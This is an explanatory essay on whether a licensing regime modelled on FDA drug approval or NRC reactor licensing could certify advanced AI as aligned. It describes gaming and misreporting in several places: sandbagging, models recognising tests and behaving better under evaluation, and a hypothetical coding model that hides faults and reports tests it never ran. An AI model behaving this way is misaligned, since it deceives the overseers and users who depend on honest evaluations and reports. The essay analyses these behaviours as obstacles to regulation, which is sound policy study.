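# Licensing and regulatory approval as a way to certify that advanced AI is aligned

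## What it would mean for a regulator to find an AI system aligned

Regulatory approval means that nobody may sell a product until a public authority has examined and approved it. Medicines need this kind of approval, and nuclear reactors and airliners enter service under comparable rules. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed similar treatment for the most advanced AI systems. Most of the proposals concern safety in general, but they raise the narrower question of whether an official body could examine an AI system and rule that it is aligned, as a drug regulator rules that a medicine is safe and effective. "Aligned" here means roughly that the system reliably does what the people responsible for it intend.

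### Frontier models and alignment

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early paper that included licensing among the options, defined them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.) They chose "could" deliberately, because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, so a rule has to cover a model before anyone knows. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute, and suggested starting with models whose training used more than a very large amount of computing power. Legislators have since added company size as a criterion. A draft federal bill in the United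 States covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching and when it meets new situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Other writers use "alignment" to mean an activity rather than a property of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)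 calls it an effort.

An inspector can confirm that a company tried to align its model, but that finding is only about the company's conduct. If a regulator rules that the model itself is aligned, the ruling could be wrong however hard the company tried.

The definition also leaves open whose intentions count. A model that helps a user forge prescriptions is doing what the user wants, so the definition needs the word "legitimately", and somebody has to write down the intended behaviour before anyone can check for it. Engineers divide this work into two parts, which the Singapore document calls validation (checking whether the builders built the right system) and verification (checking whether they built it correctly). A regulator ruling on alignment would have to do both, since a model can match its specification perfectly and still do harm that the specification failed to rule out.

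Alignment is easily confused with several other properties, including capability. Capability is what a system can do, while alignment concerns what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates safety tests of capability from those of propensity, and notes that capability tests have historically had most of the attention. For *PropensityBench* (2025), researchers offered models dangerous tools and measured whether the models would use them. Under standard tests, OpenAI's o3 showed a propensity of 2.2 per cent and its o4-mini 7.8 per cent. Under pressure, even models with similarly low scores went much higher, up to 59.3 per cent. Those models are now old, but the researchers' more general result bears directly on licensing, because they found that a model's capability was a poor guide to how safely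 it behaved.

Safeguards against misuse are also a separate matter, because they are meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen is protecting the public from its user, but the refusal is no evidence about how the model will act when it works alone on a task that its user set in good faith. Such safeguards can be fragile too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that malicious users can retrain open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, to remove the refusals.

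Containment relies on measures outside the system, such as closed networks, limited permissions, monitoring, and a person who can stop it. These measures can keep a system safe without showing that it is aligned. Uuk and colleagues write that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while strong enough outside measures might control an unaligned one.

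### Permission before release, liability after harm

The law can step in before a risky product reaches the public or after it has hurt someone. A restaurant needs a permit before it opens, while a householder with a broken front step needs no permit but pays if a visitor falls. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modelled mainly on American aircraft certification, takes the first approach. Under approval regulation, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Under liability, a firm can release a product whenever it likes but must compensate the people it injures. Penalties work similarly, except that the money goes to the state.

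Liability has the advantage that no official has to predict anything. A court looks at a harm that has already happened, when most of the facts are known, and the threat of paying gives the developer, who knows the product best, a reason to take care. Liability works badly when the harm is larger than any company could pay for, or when no payment could undo it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces much of the support for licensing to this worry about severe harm. Open-weight release adds to the worry because nobody can recall the weights once they are public, even if a regulator withdraws permission a month later.

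Approval has the opposite weakness, because the official must say yes or no on the evidence available beforehand. Smith thinks many carefully evaluated models will probably still reveal new capabilities and vulnerabilities once people are using them. Legislators can combine the two approaches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which members of the US Congress put forward in the week of 4 December 2026. The draft would have government evaluators test models before deployment and would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

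Approval "before release" can come at several stages. Smith describes three points at which a government could require a licence: when a company assembles a large computing cluster, when a developer trains a model on it, and when the developer deploys the model. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. Licensing would start this early largely for security, since someone can steal a model before its developer releases it. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator also authorises training first. During training, the regulator lists requirements and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. The regulator then permits deployment if the results satisfy the list. In either process, the regulator could rule on alignment only near the end, because there is no model to examine before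 training.

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It usually comes with conditions, and the authority can take it back. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements, such as the hallmark an assay office puts on a gold ring to confirm its purity. A certificate is often one condition of a licence, but the licence itself only gives permission. The authority that issues a driving licence does not promise that the holder will drive well, and a government could likewise license a frontier model without stating that it was aligned.

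The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence, and that side loses if the evidence is missing. On a train, the burden is on the passenger. A passenger who cannot show a ticket pays the fare again, and the inspector need not prove that the passenger never bought one. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. A school may accept a parent's note for a missed lesson but require a doctor's letter for a missed exam.

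The burden and standard of proof matter most when evidence is scarce, as it is for alignment. Missing evidence keeps a model off the market if the developer must prove it is aligned, but allows its release if the regulator must prove it is dangerous. If the developer bears the burden and the standard is high enough, an approval scheme is in effect a ban.

### Four findings a regulator might make

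The most modest finding a regulator could make is that the developer followed its procedures, meaning it wrote a safety plan, ran the tests it had promised and reported its accidents. This is close to what existing American state laws call for. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes California's SB 53 as requiring the largest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and report the most critical incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor can check records to see whether a developer met these duties, but the model might still be dangerous if the safety plan was poor.

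A regulator that makes a capability finding goes further and concludes that the model itself cannot do some specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The regulator depends on testers to have drawn out the model's full abilities. The Singapore document warns of "sandbagging", in which a model that can tell it is being tested understates its harmful abilities. The finding also goes out of date quickly, and regulators will be unable to make it for many frontier models, because developers are trying to make them more capable. The same document reports that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out high risk from misuse in biology and in cyberattacks.

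For a model that does have dangerous abilities, the regulator can make a risk finding, which states that the risk from this model, in this use and with these precautions, is acceptably low. Misuse safeguards and containment count towards the finding, so it covers the model, its use and its precautions together and lapses if any of them changes. The finding also requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, which no test can supply. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan's office, 2026), a federal bill that its sponsor has since revised, refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It counts as catastrophic a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. Those figures define how severe a catastrophe must be, but not how small a chance of one is acceptable.

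Rules that explicitly address misaligned behaviour also tend to cover only the risks it poses. Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. In a version of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. A company could keep that promise with a misaligned model if it contained the model well enough.

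An alignment finding would state that the model itself pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend, even in untested settings and when nobody is looking. *Alignment Plausibility*, a July 2026 proposal for AI in healthcare, is the closest thing to a worked proposal. It treats a system's alignment with positive outcomes as the central question for a health regulator, who would ask for an account of the values the system acts on, the training meant to instil them and the mechanisms that oversee the system in use. The name borrows from biological plausibility, the idea that a claim about the body gains support from a credible account of how it could be true. But a claim of alignment plausibility covers the finished product, including its guardrails and interface, so containment can make up for doubts about the model. A finding on that basis would fall somewhere between a risk finding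 and an alignment finding.

The four findings run from the weakest claim about the model's conduct to the strongest, but a stronger finding does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, an aligned model might have every dangerous capability on a regulator's list and never use any of them against the intentions of the people it works for.

A regulator can make several favorable findings about an AI system without establishing that it is aligned. Suppose a developer builds a model to write and repair software for a bank. The developer publishes a safety plan and follows it, which an auditor confirms from the logs. Testers spend weeks trying to get useful help with a biological weapon and fail, because the model's training data contained almost no biology. The bank runs the model on a closed network, doesn't let it install anything, and has an engineer read every change before it goes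 live. A regulator could properly find that the developer followed its procedures, that the model lacks the weapons capability, and that the risk in this use is acceptably low.

Suppose that training rewarded the model whenever a checker passed its work, and that the model came to aim at passing checks rather than at writing software that runs correctly. While the bank's engineers read every line, both aims lead to the same behaviour, because sound code is the surest way to pass a careful review. At another firm, where nobody reads the code, the model begins to hide faults it cannot fix and to report tests it never ran. The model was already misaligned at the bank when the regulator signed the findings, even though every finding was correct. More tests of the same kind might not have exposed this. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu,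 2026) makes the general point that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it.

As of 4 December 2026, no regulator appears to have the legal power to rule on whether a frontier model is aligned. In an inventory of 21 governance instruments up to early 2026, Seth and Sankarapu found that regimes from the EU to South Korea relied on documented risk management, testing, incident reports and conformity assessment (a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements). The US MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, was still a bill on 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

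People who want to change that disagree about which model to copy. Some favour drug approval, and some the licensing of nuclear reactors. Others prefer certification against technical standards, as in the EU, or private auditors supervised by a government that can block a release. Some critics reject the goal itself, arguing that no licence could certify alignment because nobody knows how to establish it. Others object to any government gatekeeping over AI.

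## The case for drug-style approval

People who want governments to approve AI systems before release usually have in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) trace the agency's strength to its combined power to demand tests and refuse products. Companies that need the FDA's approval have good reason to run their trials the way it wants, whereas an authority that can only ask for tests has little influence over how well companies run them.

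### How the FDA approves a drug

Section 355 of Title 21 of the US Code forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Years before applying, a company tests a promising molecule on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to give it to people. The molecule becomes an "investigational new drug", so the agency knows about the human trials before they start.

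In Phase I the company gives the drug to people who do not have the disease, to look for basic toxicity. In Phases II and III it gives the drug to patients, to study whether it is safe for them and whether it works. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

The company then files its application, which must include full reports of the investigations, the drug's composition, a description of how the company makes it, and specimens of the proposed label. The label states what the drug is for, who should take it and how much. The FDA judges the drug only under the conditions of use on the label, so approval for one kind of cancer does not extend to another.

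FDA reviewers study the application and approve or refuse it. A company facing refusal can have a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. Once the drug is on sale, the agency can require further trials (often called Phase IV), collect reports of side effects, inspect factories, seek changes to the label and withdraw the drug.

### What the company has to prove

The law treats safety and effectiveness separately. On safety, the text on GovInfo requires the FDA to refuse an application that lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". The FDA must also refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, which gains nothing by leaving a possible safety problem untested.

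To show that a drug is effective, the company needs "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The controls separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that gets better by itself, the placebo effect and observer bias, according to the FDA's rule, 21 CFR 314.126 (available in CustomsMobile's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*). For example, most people with a cold recover within two weeks, so a hundred recoveries among people who took a cold remedy don't show that it works unless they are compared with recoveries among people who took a placebo.

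Chemotherapy makes many patients very ill, but the FDA approves it because untreated cancer is worse. Congress has told the agency to weigh benefits and risks within a structured framework, so whether it judges a drug safe depends on what the drug treats.

This standard took decades to build. A 1906 federal law let officials act only against medicines already on sale. *Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled mainly on aircraft certification, recounts that in 1937 a company shipped 633 crates of a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

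The U.S. Congress later required proof of effectiveness, in *Public Law 87-781* (1962), after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The law also set the definition of substantial evidence that still stands. The FDA's practice was to ask for two successful trials. In 1997 Congress amended the definition so that the agency could accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that from then on the two-trial rule was agency practice, not a statutory requirement.

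In February 2026 the FDA changed its practice too. Its commissioner, Makary, and a senior official, Prasad, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. They also gave the arithmetic behind the old two-trial rule. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will still favour it by luck about 250 times in 10,000. Two independent trials will both favour it about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

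Prasad and Makary argued that biological knowledge now provides much of the reassurance that the second trial used to give. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Scientists understood how it worked, and its effect later showed up in national death statistics. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The campaign group Public Citizen complained that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence. The FDA's leadership has since changed, but the agency's discretion to accept a single trial comes from the 1997 statute.

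### Approval on a stand-in measure

Some benefits of a drug, such as longer survival, take years to observe. A trial that waits for them may finish long after many patients could have used the drug. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore offered accelerated approval (described in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). A company shows that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, and then runs a confirmatory trial. Tumour size can stand in for survival, and average blood sugar for the long-term damage of diabetes. Carpenter and Ezell report that in some fields of medicine most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogates.

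A surrogate measure can mislead even when the reasoning behind it is good. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died, even though the drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats.

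The confirmatory trial exists to catch such mistakes, but follow-up after approval is often slow. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### What the supporters want

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system for the technology, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. On a podcast broadcast on 6 October 2026, Hinton said that nobody can simply invent a drug and start selling it. The company first has to convince the FDA, which takes a lot of work and, by his estimate, about a billion dollars. He thought that AI should face at least a requirement of that kind, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview.

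Hinton does not want AI development to stop. In a longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. He also raises the concern that a model might behave more safely in tests than in use. This is a problem for his proposal, because the evidence a company could bring to an AI regulator before release would be mostly test results.

*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed procedure. Its staged process would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. To get permission to train, a developer would have to describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's capabilities would develop during training, and show that agreed security measures were in place. A model that met the regulator's requirements for release, called the certification basis, would receive a deployment card, which, like a drug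 label, would state the conditions of legal use.

The proposal gives several reasons to expect drug-style approval to work for AI. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few to watch. Those companies all develop models in much the same sequence, so the regulator could place checks at fixed stages. Developers know far more about their models than the government or the public does, and an approval process would make them share what they know. The proposal also cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 on more than ten million flights a year.

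The aviation record shows what approval can achieve once engineers know what to test. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI has not reached that point. The main difficulties it lists include writing requirements that together guarantee a model is ready for release, and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. Two of its three urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation techniques and to start specifying what readiness means. Its certification basis is well designed, but someone still has to specify what it should require for alignment.

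The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's regulation of drugs and medical devices in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). It proposed approval gates during the development and deployment of foundation models, where developers would have to prove that their systems are safe. The proposal also covers companies that build products on these models, whose choices about monitoring and safeguards can change the risk considerably.

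*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that requiring approval helps to create the knowledge needed to grant it. Supporters can use this argument to answer the objection that nobody yet knows how to test AI well enough for an approval system to work. A company that doesn't need approval has little to gain from paying for a rigorous test, because the results may hurt its sales. If approval is required, the company cannot sell its product until it has run the test, and the regulator collects results from the whole industry.

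In Carpenter and Ezell's account, drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than they would. The companies also protect their reputation with the agency, since most of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. An AI company that releases several models a year would have a similar incentive.

The history of the FDA only partly supports AI Now's argument. The agency's demands and the science of clinical trials did develop together, but much of the science came from elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell credit the National Cancer Institute with a large part in developing phased trials. The first drug reviewers could also recognise the harm they were trying to prevent, because poisoned patients fall ill. A regulator looking for misalignment would start without any agreed sign of it, so even with the power to demand evidence,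 it would still have to work out what evidence to demand.

### Alignment under the drug test

Suppose a developer asked a regulator that used the FDA's legal test to certify its model as aligned. The regulator would first need to know what condition the product treats, since a drug is effective if it helps with the disease on its label. It makes most sense to treat the model as the drug and misalignment as a possible side effect, because the developer is selling the model. One could instead treat the model as the patient, misalignment as the disease and alignment training as the drug. A trial could then show that the training works, but the training isn't the product being sold.

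That choice matters legally because the statute sets different standards for effectiveness and safety. Effectiveness requires substantial evidence, while safety, which covers side effects, requires adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods. A developer would therefore have to use every serious method researchers had, including attempts to read a model's internal workings. If those methods together could not show that the model was aligned, the regulator would have to refuse approval.

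Weighing benefits against risks would be harder for AI than for drugs. Chemotherapy harms the same patient whose cancer it may shrink, while a general-purpose model may harm people who have never used it. The model also has thousands of uses, so the regulator would have no single benefit on a label to weigh against the risk.

A regulator can check that two copies of a model's parameters match exactly, so in that respect a model is easier to identify than a pill. But people rarely use the parameters alone. The system they use also includes instructions from the company that deploys it, tools the model can operate, and sometimes further training. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter a system's behaviour and its risks. Even with all of a model's parameters, a regulator can learn very little from them about what the model will do, whereas a chemist who knows a drug's composition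 can predict a good deal about how it will act in the body.

Researchers can run a controlled experiment on alignment training by training two copies of a model, giving only one of them the alignment training, and comparing how often each misbehaves. This can show that the training helped, but not that the model is aligned, because a large improvement may leave a serious fault behind. Drug trials also protect against biased observation by hiding from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. In an alignment trial, researchers would need to hide from the model whether it is in a trial at all.

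A drug company recruits patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. Testing a model the same way would require a representative sample of the situations it will meet, but nobody can randomly sample situations that have not happened yet. Even a perfect sample could not rule out rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could fail about 300 times a day and still be consistent with that result.

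The comparison with drugs works rather well for dose. A model that drafts text for a person to read is at a low dose. The dose rises as the model gets longer tasks, wider permissions and less supervision, or as more copies run at once. A regulator could raise the dose in stages, as researchers do in early drug trials, and state the permitted maximum on the licence. But good behaviour at a low dose may be a poor guide to behaviour at a high one, because wider permissions give the model new opportunities. An approval limited to a particular dose would also be a finding about the model's risk at that dose, not about whether the model is aligned.

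### Test scores as surrogate endpoints

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. For alignment, the outcome that matters is whether a model acts against its users' legitimate intentions once it has real work and real access. Before release, testers can only measure how often it does so in staged situations, so the score is a surrogate endpoint.

Medical researchers validate a surrogate by gathering trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, and checking whether drugs that improved one also improved the other. Nobody appears to have done this at any scale for alignment scores. It looks feasible for everyday misconduct, since developers could compare how often each successive model ignores instructions in tests with how often it does so in customers' logs. A regulator with the FDA's powers could require such studies as a condition of approval. The studies would be useful,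 but they would not validate the scores for severe and rare harms, because there are too few outcomes to compare them with.

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, a problem that medical surrogates such as tumour shrinkage do not have. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach models to do this. Developers can also train a model on situations similar to the test, which may improve its score without changing its conduct elsewhere. In PropensityBench, low scores did not carry over even from one staged test to another once the researchers added pressure.

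Requiring two trials offers little protection if an AI model can recognise when it is being tested. A second drug trial helps because a useless drug would have to pass both by chance, and passing one by chance does not make it more likely to pass the other. But a model that passes one test because it recognises it as a test will probably pass the next for the same reason, and running a thousand more will not help.

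Prasad and Makary said that even under their relaxed policy, the FDA may ask for more trials when a product has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific" mechanism or when it affects a surrogate outcome. Both descriptions fit a frontier model whose developer offers test scores as evidence of alignment. No one can yet explain how a large model works in as much detail as scientists could explain imatinib, so regulators would also lack the reassurance that Prasad and Makary expect from biology.

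Under accelerated approval, a regulator approves a drug on a surrogate measure and requires a confirmatory trial later. This suits patients who have a fatal disease and no good treatment, because waiting is dangerous for them. Delaying a new AI model rarely harms its users as much. A regulator that approved a model on its test scores would also be relying on public use as the confirmatory trial, and any harms might spread well beyond the people who had agreed to use the model.

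### Where the comparison fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that let drug approval work and find many of them missing or uncertain in AI. They argue that it is hard to decide when a modified model becomes a new product, and hard to pool evidence. Thousands of patients' experiences with a drug can go into one dataset because they all took the same molecule, but reports about a model are much harder to combine when hundreds of companies have each modified it.

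They also think theft before release is a greater risk for AI models than for drugs. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, whereas a thief who copies a model's parameters can use them at once.

The FDA gets a lot of help from other institutions. Doctors control who receives a drug, insurers pay only for recognised treatments, and courts compensate people injured by drugs. AI has few such institutions so far. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that built it, and it may lack the staff, money and access to test it properly. If training became much cheaper, the regulator could also have to oversee many small developers instead of a few large ones.

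The largest gap is in knowledge of what can go wrong. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency. With AI, regulators may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may not be able to name other harms at all, because testers who try to provoke bad behaviour mostly look for things they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

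The remaining problems concern enforcement. Some drug companies fail to report important trials, and AI developers face far less scrutiny. A developer might train a model without telling anyone, although a very large training run needs so much computing power that the supplier would probably notice. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. This would matter more for AI than for medicine, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model could harm people in countries that had refused to approve it.

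Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks as the greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. Medicine did not have all the conditions for approval at first either, and governments took most of a century to build them. Lighter rules on registration, testing and incident reports could help build them for AI by showing which harms occur and which tests predict them. They also do not think that countries must always compete to weaken their rules, since European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation and moved towards it. They admit that learning through lighter rules has a serious drawback, because the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough, and it might be irreversible.

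Their suggestion seems sound for ordinary failures, which happen often enough to learn from. For catastrophic misalignment, the regulator must either approve models without adequate evidence while the science develops or keep them off the market until then. The drug statute requires regulators to refuse approval when the evidence is inadequate.

AI Now concludes that FDA-style approval suits some parts of the industry better than others, and applications better than the base models they are built on. Like a drug under review, a system that reads chest scans has a stated use, a known group of patients, and something to compare it with, in this case radiologists. A base model has none of these until somebody builds a product on it. But a regulator that looked only at applications could miss a fault they all inherited from the base model, especially if it was too rare to show up in any single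 one.

The FDA also does not require the same evidence for every product it authorises as it does for drugs. It has authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, mostly through less demanding routes than drug approval. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of them had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A legislature that wanted an FDA for AI would have to specify which of the FDA's standards it meant.

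## The case for reactor-style licensing

Nuclear regulators judge the risk of a meltdown mainly by analyzing the plant's design, supported by tests of its parts. They can't count meltdowns the way a drug company counts side effects in patients, because meltdowns have to be so rare that no operator could run enough reactors for long enough to count them, and the public would not accept the experiment. This approach appeals to people who worry about catastrophic misalignment, because an AI regulator could not wait to count catastrophes either.

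### How a US reactor gets its licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its oldest procedure, set out in Part 50 of its regulations, has two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary analysis of the design and the site, including earthquakes, floods and how many people live nearby. NRC staff review the application, a committee of independent experts advises on it, and opponents can contest it at a hearing. The permit lets the company build the plant but not run it. When construction is nearly complete, the company submits its final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence.

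Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, lets companies settle some questions earlier. The NRC can approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor, or certify a standard design for use at several plants. It can also grant a combined licence to build and operate, but the company may not start the reactor until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria in the licence.

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that running the plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The NRC's rule, *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* (eCFR), requires "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public. The NRC must also find that the company built what it had permission to build and has the technical skill to run the plant.

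Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "adequate protection" has a numerical definition. In a 2009 dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the NRC declined to equate reasonable assurance with 95 per cent confidence or any other percentage. It said the finding rests on technical judgement and compliance with its rules. In 1987, a federal appeals court held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, but that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

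If opponents contest a reactor licence, the applicant has to show that its case is more likely right than wrong. Most of the protection comes from the hundreds of pages of engineering rules that the applicant must prove the plant meets, rather than from this seemingly low standard of proof. An AI regulator that copied the phrase "reasonable assurance" without comparable rules would get very little protection from it.

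### Deciding in stages

In 1956 a company applied to build a new type of reactor, a fast breeder, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The government's expert committee was noncommittal about its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC existed, still issued a provisional construction permit. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there without undue risk, and put off its definitive safety finding until the company asked to operate the plant.

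Three labour unions argued that the Commission had to make the full safety finding before construction began. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that the company might solve its remaining problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission could not consider the money already spent when it decided on the operating licence.

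Justice Douglas, in a dissent that Justice Black joined, doubted that officials would ignore the money already spent. He wrote that once a company has spent millions, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". The reactor, Fermi 1, got its operating licence in 1963. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but no dangerous release reached the public.

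The case shows how a regulator could authorise the training of an AI model on a tentative safety finding and leave the definitive one until later, much as *Certified Safe* proposes. This two-step approach works if finishing the project will provide the missing evidence. A finished reactor provides a lot of it, because engineers can measure the flow of coolant and compare it with their calculations. Developers can test a trained model, but they have no calculation of how it should behave to compare the results with. Douglas's objection is also stronger for AI, because a developer can use an unlicensed model inside the company, whereas a reactor without an operating licence sits idle.

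### The rules in late 2026

The NRC is now rewriting much of this system. A third route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC said it wrote Part 50 around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 is optional and less prescriptive than the older routes, which remain open, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In return, applicants must do more analysis, including "robust risk models", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. An operating licence under Part 53 still depends on a finding of reasonable assurance, in the same words as before.

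President Trump ordered a broader overhaul in May 2025. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the NRC at most 18 months to make a final decision on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. It also tells the NRC to finish revising its regulations by 23 November 2026. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027, according to *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026).

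The NRC has already finalized some of the changes. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which hearings will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, and most should end within about a year. The rule doesn't change the standards for a licence. In November the NRC also narrowed its expert committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

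Another final NRC rule would be useful to an AI regulator. It lets a company seeking a commercial licence rely on the energy or defence department's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor. The company must show how the earlier review satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any change in design, site or safety assumptions. Several government bodies already test AI models, and a licensing authority could accept their results on similar terms. A developer would then have to explain, for example, why a test of the model without internet access still counts once the model has that access.

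### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

The risk models that Part 53 calls for come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to apply the method to whole nuclear plants.

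Analysts first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each event, they work out which safety systems have to respond and which broken parts would stop each system from responding. They then estimate the frequency of every sequence that ends with a damaged reactor core and add up the frequencies.

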